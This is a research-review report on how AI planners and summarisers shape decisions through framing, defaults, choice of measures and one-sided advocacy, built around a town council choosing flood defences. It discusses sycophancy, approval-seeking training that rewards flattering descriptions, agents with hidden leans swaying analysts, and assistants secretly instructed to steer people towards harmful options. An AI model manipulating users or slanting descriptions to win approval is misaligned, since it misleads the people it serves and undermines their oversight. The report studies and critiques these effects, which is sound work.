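The test doesn't always identify one best frame. Suppose the council reads that the barrier protects 9,000 households, approves it, and a year later is glad that most of the town is safe. Suppose instead that it reads about the 1,000 exposed households, chooses relocation, and a year later is glad that it looked after the people in most danger. Both decisions pass the test because the frame shaped the council's later judgment as well as its choice.

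Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, finds this conflict in Thaler and Sunstein's own reasoning. They judge a person's choices against that person's "purified" preferences, roughly what the person would want without errors of judgment. But behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of the alternatives, so there is nothing definite to purify. Thaler and Sunstein relied on that same finding to argue that influence is unavoidable. The word "themselves" is also awkward for a council choosing on behalf of 10,000 households, because those outside the barrier may judge the result quite differently from councillors who live behind it.

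In *Hayekian behavioral economics*, Sunstein proposes applying the standard by asking what people choose when they are consistent, informed, active, free of biases and attentive to the whole problem. The consistency condition can be applied to the 100 councils. If no council reacts in the opposite direction to the others, 50 approve the barrier under either wording, 30 reject it under either wording, and 20 change their decision with the wording. Of the 80 consistent councils, 50, or about 63%, favour the barrier. A planner might take this as a reason to use the favourable wording with the remaining 20.

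But those 20 councils may differ from the rest. Perhaps the decision is more finely balanced in their towns, in which case the majority elsewhere is a poor guide to what they would decide on reflection. In a critical reply, *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, Sugden (2023) describes the method as basing policy on the choices of idealised choosers instead of the choices people actually make. Sunstein applied it to greenhouse gases and argued that it might favour fuel economy standards for new cars over a carbon tax. The method can therefore lead to policies that restrict people's choices, even though it starts from what they want.

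### Approximate neutrality and choice engines

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be fully politically neutral, much as Thaler and Sunstein argue that no cafeteria can arrange its food neutrally. They define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. A moderate position is still a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers also introduce biases. Even a model that was neutral on average could give a biased answer, because its answers vary by chance.

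However, they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. In a single answer, a system can refuse, reply indirectly, present all reasonable viewpoints or label its own bias. Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike, mirror each user's views or publish its biases. The eighth way is to have many systems with different biases, so that users can compare them.

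Several of these would be useless to the council. A planner that refuses to discuss barriers favours nobody but doesn't help the council decide, and one that mirrors the council's existing opinion defeats the purpose of asking. Presenting all reasonable options and treating them consistently would suit a planner better. Labels are probably less effective than they seem, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can still influence the political decisions of users who know about its bias.

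They also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented a range of viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on small samples found 75% agreement. This classification also cannot show whether an answer that covers both sides makes one sound more attractive, which is the main worry with a planner.

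Sunstein (2024) is more interested in whether AI can help people choose well than in whether it can be neutral. *Brave New World?* defines a "choice engine" as a tool that uses information about a person and their preferences to make one or more recommendations. It might offer a simple menu, or label the options Good, Better and Best. A more paternalistic version could ask "are you sure?" or block some choices altogether. Choice engines are meant to make up for missing information and for errors such as ignoring the running costs of a cheap car. Sunstein suggests that such a tool could give each person a short answer or a full one by default, depending on which the AI thinks they would choose if informed and unbiased.

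His own experiments with ChatGPT show how its answers can influence choices. He asked which large dog would suit a suburban house and received eight breeds, with golden retrievers first. He called the answer excellent, although his favorite breed, the Labrador, came second. The order was harmless because he knows a lot about dogs, but someone who knew nothing about them might have chosen a golden retriever. He also asked for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and ChatGPT supplied ten techniques, including quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price and adding an unattractive third car to make the one the seller wants to sell look like good value.

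Sunstein has called for legal safeguards against deceptive choice engines. He repeats the call in *Liberal AI* (2026), where he also argues that choice engines can respect freedom of choice. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. The essay reads Sunstein as starting from the liberal idea that people should choose freely because they know their own interests best, then describing a machine that can identify those interests better than they can. People would keep the right to choose otherwise, but they would have less and less reason to use it.

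### What to ask of a planner

A council cannot sensibly demand that its planner have no influence, but it can demand that the planner's own preference not determine how it presents the options. The planner would then describe every flood defence using the same measures, in similar detail, and with losses as well as gains, whichever one it favoured. To test this, the council could ask for a second version in which relocation and the barrier had swapped costs and benefits. Any favourable wording that the barrier's benefits had earned it in the first version should now describe relocation.

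If the planner thinks the barrier is best, it should recommend it openly and give reasons the council can dispute, without letting that preference influence the verbs it uses to describe the options or the deadline it sets. If there has to be a default when nobody replies, it should usually be the option that is easiest to undo. That normally means not starting work, although in a town expecting a storm next week, delay could be harder to reverse.

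Even a planner that followed these rules would influence the vote through its choice of measures. A comparison based on the number of households protected will probably favour the barrier, and one based on who bears the remaining risk may favour relocation. Choosing the measures means deciding what matters to the town, so the council should choose them itself, preferably before it knows which option each measure favours.

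## Why do AI summaries favour some options over others?

A planner can favour one option without anyone intending it. Shortening its sources can change their tone, and the wording of those sources can also affect its output. Like human analysts, it tends to use some measures over others. Its developers may also train it to produce plans that people approve, which rewards attractive descriptions as well as good plans. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in product reviews, shopping and data analysis, so applying their findings to a flood plan involves some guesswork.

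### Shortening changes the tone

If the flood planner summarises a 40-page report on relocation in two sentences for the council, the summary may be more or less favourable than the report. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested models from five families and found that, on average, the tone of the summary differed from the tone of its source in 26.42% of cases.

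The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs whose labels differed. To measure emphasis, they split each source into three equal parts and scored how close in meaning the summary was to each. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if its score for the first part was at least 0.05 higher than its score for the middle, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In the final version, 10.12% of summaries did this.

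Summaries rarely reversed the tone of their source. In the first version, no model turned more than about 2% of either set of texts from positive to negative, or from negative to positive. Summaries more often lost the tone of their source. Three of the four models turned 6% to 7% of the reviews from positive to neutral, and the fourth did so with 21%. In the news interviews, 9% to 13% went from negative to neutral, though 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. This flattening could help or harm any option. If an enthusiastic report on the barrier and a worried one on relocation both came out neutral, relocation would look better to the council than in its source.

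A summary isn't always wrong when its sentiment label differs from the original text's. In one example, a buyer praises a tablet's speed, weight and price, complains about its storage, and finally returns it. The summary drops the praise but keeps the complaints and the return, and the label changes from neutral to negative. The summary may still reflect the buyer's verdict fairly, since they returned the tablet. Similarly, a summary may stress the beginning of a text because the writer put the main point there.

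The researchers tried 18 remedies, which often improved one measure and worsened another. When they told the model Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser, it changed the tone of reviews about as often as before (15.2% against 14.5%), and the share of its summaries that favoured the beginning of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Having it summarise each third of the text separately improved its coverage of the whole but raised that share to 15.1%.

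These figures describe the texts, not their effect on readers' decisions. In the final version, Alessa and colleagues added a test in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the researchers acknowledged the low stakes of their tests and warned that the effect could be more extreme where the stakes are higher, though they did not measure this.

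Better models will probably misjudge tone less often. The models in this study included GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma-3-27B-IT, according to UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users?* Much stronger models now exist. But even a perfect model would have to choose what to leave out when summarising 40 pages in two sentences.

### Models respond to the wording they read

Much of what a planner reads comes from people with something to sell. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such material sways 17 models. Each model acted as a shopper with two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. In some trials, one product had an extra line under its title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. The study ran more than 80,000 trials, and also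 had 30 people make 50 choices each between the same pairs of products.

The paper concludes that the models were far more easily swayed than the people. This was true of every model when the effects of ratings, prices, order and the added lines were averaged. Much of the gap came from ratings, however. A higher rating made most models over 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people. Choosing the better-rated of two similar products isn't obviously an error, although Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality.

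People and models responded much more similarly to the added lines alone. These lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 points, and nine of the 17 models moved by less than that. The largest effects on models, up to 62 points, appeared when both products had the same rating and price. The researchers did not test people under those conditions, so the size of the effect on human shoppers is unknown.

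The effect of order is easier to call a bias, because the order in which a shopper opens two pages gives no information about the products. The table gives results for five pairs of models, each pair from one developer, when the products' ratings and prices were equal. A positive number means the added line, or being seen first, made the model more likely to choose a product.

| Larger model / smaller model | Effect of an added line (points) | Effect of being seen first (points) |
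|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 Nano | 53 / 12 | −5 / −44 |
| GPT-4.1 / GPT-4.1 Nano | 57 / 0 | −14 / 93 |
| GPT-4o / GPT-4o Mini | 62 / 12 | −40 / −51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 / Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56 / −6 | −24 / −43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 / 35 | −47 / −51 |

In every pair of models, order affected the larger one less and the added recommendation affected it more. This suggests that arbitrary effects such as order will shrink as models improve, while the response to recommendations could grow. That response may not be a fault, since a recommendation is useful when two products are otherwise equal. But it could lead a capable planner to pass on a contractor's claims about its own barrier more faithfully than a weak planner would.

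*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found that they showed bias between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time on average. Models with more than 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were up to 39.5% less susceptible, and more detailed instructions also reduced bias.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording alone by asking 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A survive whatever happens, and people who choose B die unless enough others choose B too. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when told that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when told that everyone survives if more than half choose B.

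That is a presentation effect of 64.5 points, larger than in Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, but the second wording is less complete. It leaves the reader to work out that people who choose A are always safe, and it doesn't say what happens if the vote splits exactly in half. Part of the effect may come from these omissions, as with "200 people will be saved". The study also used only one pair of wordings, and models differed widely. DeepSeek's chose B in 25% of answers under the first wording and 35% under the second, while Mistral's went from 0% to 100%.

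Defaults affect models as well. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play single rounds of two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes up to 30 tokens from a shared resource that pays less per token as the group takes more. In the contribution game, each player puts in up to 30 tokens and loses them if the group's total is below 60. The researchers sometimes filled in an answer in advance and told the model it could choose another number. They measured how much this raised the probability of the prefilled answer.

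In the extraction game, a default raised that probability by an average of 53 points when a neutral sentence introduced it, 70 points when the sentence said that the system suggested the number, and 42 points when the sentence ended with "select whatever number you prefer". The default's effect was also weakest with that phrase in the contribution game, at 15 points.

Small differences in wording could change a model's answer. One default in the extraction game was 26 tokens, a number that no sensible strategy would produce. Qwen3.5-9B gave it a 27% probability when told that the value was "pre-selected for you", 90% when told that it "has been pre-filled", and 0% under the most permissive wording. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because their method needed probabilities that those systems do not provide. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models, so a planner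 that reasons at length might be less influenced by defaults.

All three experiments recorded which option a model chose. A planner usually describes several options and leaves the choice to someone else, so applying these results to its descriptions is an inference. If the council's template arrived with "Preferred option: harbour barrier" already filled in, the planner might well describe the barrier more favourably, but the experiments did not test that.

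### Habits of method

Even a planner with neutral sources has to decide how to measure each option, and models also tend to favour certain measures. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Of these agents, 100 used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 used its larger Opus 4.6. Each agent worked separately to test the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

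One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, roughly how hard it is to predict future prices from past ones. Eighty-seven percent of the Sonnet agents measured it by autocorrelation, how closely each price change is related to earlier ones. All the Opus agents used variance ratios, which compare how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. Finance researchers accept both measures. The two models differed significantly in their choices on all six hypotheses.

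An agent's choice of measure can reverse its answer. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because when the share price rises, fewer shares can be worth more. Of 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A client's impression of the market could therefore depend on which company's agent it used.

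In the flood case, one planner might habitually count households and another the value of property. If the council asked the same planner three times and got three plans that favoured the barrier, it could mistake the planner's habit for confirmation. Asking planners built on different models would be a better check, and Gao and Xiao suggest that a mixed group may be more diverse than repeated runs of one model. Even so, a mixed group would not produce every alternative. All 150 agents in their study estimated a trend in the same general way, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, though the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

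More capable models are unlikely to lose these habits, because there is no single correct measure to find. When other AI agents reviewed the reports, 42% of the analysts changed their measure, but the spread of results stayed about the same. These habits could matter more if many towns use the same planner, because they would all receive the same choice of measure.

### Training for approval

Developers and customers may also reward a planner for getting its plans approved. In *User maximization*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argued that this kind of instruction can amount to telling the system to optimise the user. Suppose a system must choose the policy most likely to get the user's instructions carried out. If its behaviour can change those instructions, it can succeed by getting the user to ask for something easier. Making the instructions a fixed part of the goal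 removes this option, so the system can succeed only by carrying them out.

A goal of winning approval has the same problem, because approval depends on what the planner writes. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 councils approved the barrier under its favourable description. Suppose that 60 would approve it under a balanced description, and 65 would approve a sea wall under any description. A planner that aimed to win approval but always used balanced descriptions would propose the sea wall. If it could choose its wording, it would propose the barrier and mention only the 9,000 protected households. Being able to choose the wording would change which plan the council saw, even though the planner said nothing false.

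The same thing can happen during training. If developers reinforce the outputs that users approve, flattering descriptions will tend to become more common, even if no one intends this and the model has no plan to persuade anyone. The size of the effect depends on how much weight approval carries against other training goals, such as accuracy. Approval also partly reflects quality, since people do turn down bad plans. Yudkowsky identifies a pressure on the system but doesn't estimate its size.

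If that pressure is strong, we would expect models to be sycophantic, favouring what people seem to want to hear over what the evidence supports. Recent experiments show signs of this, though none tested a planner seeking approval. In the last stage of Gao and Xiao's study, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured efficiency by autocorrelation, 71% switched to the variance ratios used in those reports. Copying a highly rated method can be sensible, but it is odder that, for trading volume, most agents that had used dollars switched to shares and most that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation, probably a result of sycophancy.

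A stated belief can also slant an entire analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result, but the agents' conclusions tended to match their assigned beliefs. The gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes.

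The records of each analysis show that every agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a final model. This was hard to detect from the finished reports. Another AI system found no major error in 86% of them, and a majority of expert reviewers passed 78% of a sample of 40.

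In this experiment the researchers assigned the belief to the agent, so it doesn't show that agents adopt the beliefs of the people they work for. The shopping study comes closer to showing this. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the models almost always chose the recommended product and largely ignored price and rating. A good assistant should follow a user's stated preference, but here a single sentence outweighed nearly everything else. If the council's request mentioned that the town had always wanted a barrier, the planner might similarly investigate the barrier more thoroughly and describe it more favourably. A reviewer who saw only the finished plan would probably not notice.

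Of the influences described here, the incentive to win approval is the most likely to grow as models improve. A stronger planner rewarded for approval could better predict which true sentences will persuade a council. Making the planner more accurate would not remove the incentive, because a persuasive sentence can also be accurate. Developers would have to reward something that the description cannot change, such as how well the finished defences perform on measures the town chose before it saw any plan.

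## How far do people follow the option an AI system favours?

In a randomised trial published by three researchers in October 2026, professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured in 86% of decisions, even though a coin flip had determined which one it favoured. In other experiments, people followed AI systems towards harmful purchases and wrong answers. However, most of this research measures the influence of advice, and little of the effect it found clearly comes from framing in the strict sense, where only the description of the options changes.

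### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumption as one in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested it in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. All three were working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme at the time.

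Earlier research on reliance mostly used questions with right answers, so researchers could count how often people accepted bad advice or overrode good advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues wanted to study decisions without a right answer. When two options are equally defensible, an analyst who follows the agent has made no error, so someone checking the work for mistakes will not notice the agent's influence. The same may well be true of a council choosing between a harbour barrier and relocation.

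According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI website KIberblick, the analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Their fictional client, a farming cooperative, had run an advisory programme for farms. The analysts had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to all members or end it.

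Each analyst had to make four decisions to reach the estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the two options for each decision. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
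| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Count each farm equally | Weight by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

Any of these decisions can change the estimate. A programme that persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser could raise yield per hectare but lower yield per dollar spent. Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms improved over time with how much the others did, while levels adjustment compares how productive the two groups are after correcting for other differences between them. Weighting by production lets a few large farms dominate the average. An estimate for the full membership has to include farms that never enrolled, which might benefit less.

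Each agent's prompt, which the analyst could not see, specified which option to favour. A separate coin flip set the lean for each of the four decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. Nobody told the analysts about the leans, and KIberblick reports that none of them guessed.

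### What the coin flips changed

The researchers registered their analysis plan in a public archive, which stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. They did so only after the first 17 participants had started. The plan named four effects of the agent's lean, and the estimates came out as follows:

- **Analytical decisions:** the lean moved the choice between the two options by 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).
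- **Recommendation:** it moved the final recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069).
- **Going against the numbers:** it made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110).
- **Changing sides:** it made analysts 53 points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken (p < 0.001).

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if the lean did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the effects on analytical decisions and on changing sides meet that standard. These two are also large enough that the late registration hardly matters. It matters more for the other two, where a small change of method could move a result across the 0.05 threshold.

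The 72 points and the 86% describe the same behaviour. A coin flip chose the agent's lean, so an analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. If the lean determined 72% of the choices and had no effect on the other 28%, half of that 28% would match the lean by chance, and 72 plus 14 gives 86. If a few analysts reacted against their agent, the lean must have changed more than 72% of the choices.

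Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the opposite option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report. These figures probably rest on few cases. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions. That leaves perhaps 50 decisions where the analyst could have spoken first, and the agent would have disagreed in only about half of those. Even so, the 60% figure is higher than one might expect, since people who volunteer an opinion early are presumably the hardest to persuade.

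More often, in 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent's preferred option then worked much like a default, because the analysis went ahead with it unless the analyst objected. Some of these analysts may have silently weighed the agent's argument and agreed with it, while others may have simply deferred. The trial cannot distinguish the two groups because both make the same choice.

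KIberblick compares the pattern to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to the first number mentioned. The comparison fits the timing, since the agent usually spoke first. But an anchor can influence people without carrying any information, whereas these agents gave reasons that were sound but incomplete.

### Why the recommendation moved less

When the agent favoured rolling out the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The gap falls slightly, to 17 points, in the registered analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants.

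This gap is statistically significant under some methods but not others. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, gives a p-value of 0.037 before the adjustment and 0.069 after it. It notes that both come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double both values, putting them above 0.05. But a trial of 50 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and the 17-point estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with anything from no effect to nearly 40 points.

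The researchers' explanation is that the analysts had their own estimate and a clear threshold to guide them at this stage. The task set the threshold for a worthwhile programme at a productivity gain of 3% to 4%. If an analyst had found a gain of 6%, an agent arguing for discontinuing the programme would have been contradicting the client's own rule. The analysts had no such rule for choosing between yield per hectare and yield per operating cost.

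However, the estimate depended on the agent. In an additional analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation to roll out or discontinue from the four analytical leans alone, with 82% accuracy, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. One agent might have persuaded an analyst to measure yield per hectare, which put the estimate above the threshold, while another agent persuaded a different analyst to measure operating costs, which put it below. Both analysts could then apply the threshold faithfully and reach opposite conclusions.

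The 82% is less reliable than the 72 points, because the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, so on average only about three analysts had each combination, and sampling error alone could move the 82% by ten points or more in either direction. The result also depends on the data, which the researchers made up. If the programme had raised productivity by 20% under every method, the four leans could not have pushed anyone's estimate below the threshold.

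The same thing could happen with the flood plan. Suppose the council knows that the planner favours the barrier, so it gives the closing recommendation less weight. If the planner had already chosen to count households instead of the value of property, or to compare costs over 20 years instead of 50, the council would not have corrected for that choice, which would have influenced it more than the recommendation did.

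### Whose reasons were they?

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced analysts who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited it with the leading role. KIberblick adds that analysts who always followed the agent's lean were just as confident in their recommendations as the rest. A council would therefore learn little by asking its members how far its AI planner had influenced their votes. Turner reaches a similar conclusion about asking researchers to disclose how much they relied on AI.

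The 15% can be read more charitably. The questions asked for reasons, and a good reason is worth giving even if someone else thought of it first. People seldom credit a colleague who persuaded them, either. TecnoAndroid similarly argues that following a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. Whether these analysts' choices were still their own is a philosophical question that cannot be settled with the percentages.

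But the arguments they repeated were one-sided. According to KIberblick, the researchers attributed the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. If the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would probably have defended the opposite choice just as confidently, using the opposite arguments.

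### How far the result carries

The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leans to measure them. An ordinary agent may argue less hard for one option and have less influence, but it probably still has a lean. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. This fits Gao and Xiao's finding that models have habitual measures. The trial did not test how often people follow an agent that has a habitual choice but doesn't argue for it.

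All the analysts also worked on the same problem. They knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. An agricultural economist with a settled view on yield per hectare would probably have been harder to sway. A town council is likely to be new to both the subject and the methods, so its members might follow an AI planner at least as often as these analysts did. But councils deliberate in groups, and one sceptical member can raise an alternative nobody else considered.

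The trial cannot show whether the analysts would have done better without an agent. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Mediafax reports that these 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the agent users, and that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 agent users. The 11 were less experienced on average and had chosen for themselves to work without AI, so the gap might have little to do with the agent. But if the agent explains even part of it, analysts who avoid agents to protect their independence could do worse work as a result.

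Finally, Anthropic was studying its own product, though it isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred. The 86% is awkward for a firm whose customers want to stay in charge, while the speed and error figures make the product look good. The researchers assigned the leans to analysts by coin flip, which protects the main comparison from most kinds of bias. An independent team could still usefully repeat the trial with another company's agent, a different task and an agent that argues both sides.

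The trial measured the effect of recommendation, as this report uses the term. Changing the agent's lean changed which option it backed, which arguments it gave and which option it was likely to mention first, whereas a framing experiment would have changed only the wording. Some of the 72 points may come from wording, since an advocate naturally describes its own side attractively, but the trial gives no way to tell how many.

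### Bad options and wrong answers

Because both options were defensible, the analysts lost no quality by following their agents. Other researchers have tested what happens when an AI system steers people towards a worse option.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant considered three invented scenarios, about either money (such as which product to buy) or emotions (such as how to handle a conflict). Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, which for emotional problems were disengaging, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant.

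The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden instruction to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same kind of hidden instruction plus persuasion tactics from psychology. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 41.5% with the one that also had persuasion tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one.

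The effect was of similar size in the financial scenarios, although the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the abstract, 62.3% of people moved towards a harmful option with the manipulative assistant and 35.8% with the neutral one, a gap of 26.5 points. In the results section, the figures are 61.4% and 28.3%, a gap of 33.1 points, and these match the effect size that Sabour and colleagues report. In both versions, many people moved towards a harmful option even with an assistant that was trying to help, so the manipulative assistants caused only part of the harmful switching.

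Adding tactics from psychology made almost no difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to manipulate people this way, and that doing so takes little expertise. Each group had about 39 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the tactics. The assistants may also have come up with persuasive methods on their own once they had the aim.

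Few participants noticed the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted. For the assistant with tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did so for any assistant. The analysts in the farm trial noticed nothing, but their agents were honest, so there was less to notice.

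This study measured manipulation, and framing alone accounts for an unknown part of the 27 to 33 points it reported. The tactics the researchers labelled include diverting attention, appealing to pleasant feelings, provoking guilt and inventing urgency. Several of these could involve selective description. But the assistant also made up information in 3.9% of its financial responses, which is lying rather than framing. The scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

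The gap is much smaller than the 72 points in the farm trial, but the two figures are hard to compare. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study chose among four options and had reason to resist, since three of the options were bad for them. An honest agent arguing for a good option meets less resistance. If this explanation is right, a planner might have the most influence when it is truthful and the options are evenly matched.

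People can also follow AI advice that is false. TecnoAndroid describes research from July 2026 in which Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome, with Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Far fewer did so when the researchers showed them a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

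These experiments also measured recommendation without framing, because the suggestion was an answer rather than a new description of an option. They also show a harm that the farm trial could not. A councillor who would otherwise have said "I don't know enough about tidal barriers to vote on this" may feel ready to vote after reading an AI planner's confident paragraph, whether or not the paragraph is right.

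### A frame that the AI system didn't write

One experiment varied the frame while people worked with an AI system. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath recruited 400 people online for *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023) and gave them a task with two dials. Each dial had 24 positions, and each of the 576 combinations had a hidden score. Participants could try as many combinations as they liked before submitting one, and they earned a bonus for a high score. They did the task twice alone and twice with an AI helper that took over one dial.

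Half the participants saw their scores as gains, between 0 and 100. The others saw them as losses, between −100 and 0, and tried to lose as little as possible. The task was otherwise the same. Separately, half of all participants learned the best possible score in advance, which Gurney and colleagues call an anchor.

Both treatments changed how people worked with the helper and predicted how well they did. Some participants, particularly in the loss group, trusted the helper too much and got worse results. The helper was a simple search program that tried distant settings at first and nearby ones later, and it had no more information about the hidden scores than the participants did.

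The gain or loss comparison tests framing itself, which none of the trials with talking assistants did. The anchor is not purely a change of framing, because knowing the best possible score also helps people judge when to stop searching. However, the gain or loss frame was in the task's feedback, and the helper never described anything in words. The experiment therefore shows that a frame can change how much people rely on an AI system, but not what happens when the system chooses the frame. If the result carries over, a planner that describes flood defences by the households they leave exposed might make a council rely on it more, and also change which defence the council prefers.

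Alessa and colleagues came closest to testing an AI system's own wording. They compared people who read a model's summary of a review with people who read the original. A summary leaves things out as well as rewording them, so their result mixes the effects of framing and omission. None of these experiments separated the two by having a planner give two groups the same options, facts and recommendation in different words. The older research on frames that people wrote is still the best guide to the effect of a planner's wording alone.

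## How much can a planner settle by choosing what to show?

A council that makes no errors of reasoning can still approve twice the budget it wanted, or approve a bad barrier half the time. This can happen in simple models where the planner controls which options the council sees, what it learns about them, or how they are worded. The figures below are calculated from stated assumptions, so they show what a planner could achieve in principle.

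### Agenda control

Suppose the council would most like to spend $50 million on flood defences. It dislikes overspending and underspending equally, so $30 million is as bad as $70 million. The planner favours a $120 million barrier and makes one proposal. If the council rejects it, the budget stays at zero.

The council's ideal is $50 million, so doing nothing misses it by $50 million. The council will accept any proposal that misses by no more than that, which means anything up to $100 million. It would reject $120 million, which misses by $70 million. The planner therefore proposes $100 million and gets it. The council is indifferent between $100 million and nothing, but it would strictly prefer $99 million to nothing.

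The model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who put a budget to local voters. The agenda setter is whoever makes the proposal, and the setter's power grows as the outcome of a rejection gets worse. If a rejection left the town spending $30 million, the council would accept no more than $70 million. If the town already spent $50 million, the planner could not raise the budget at all.

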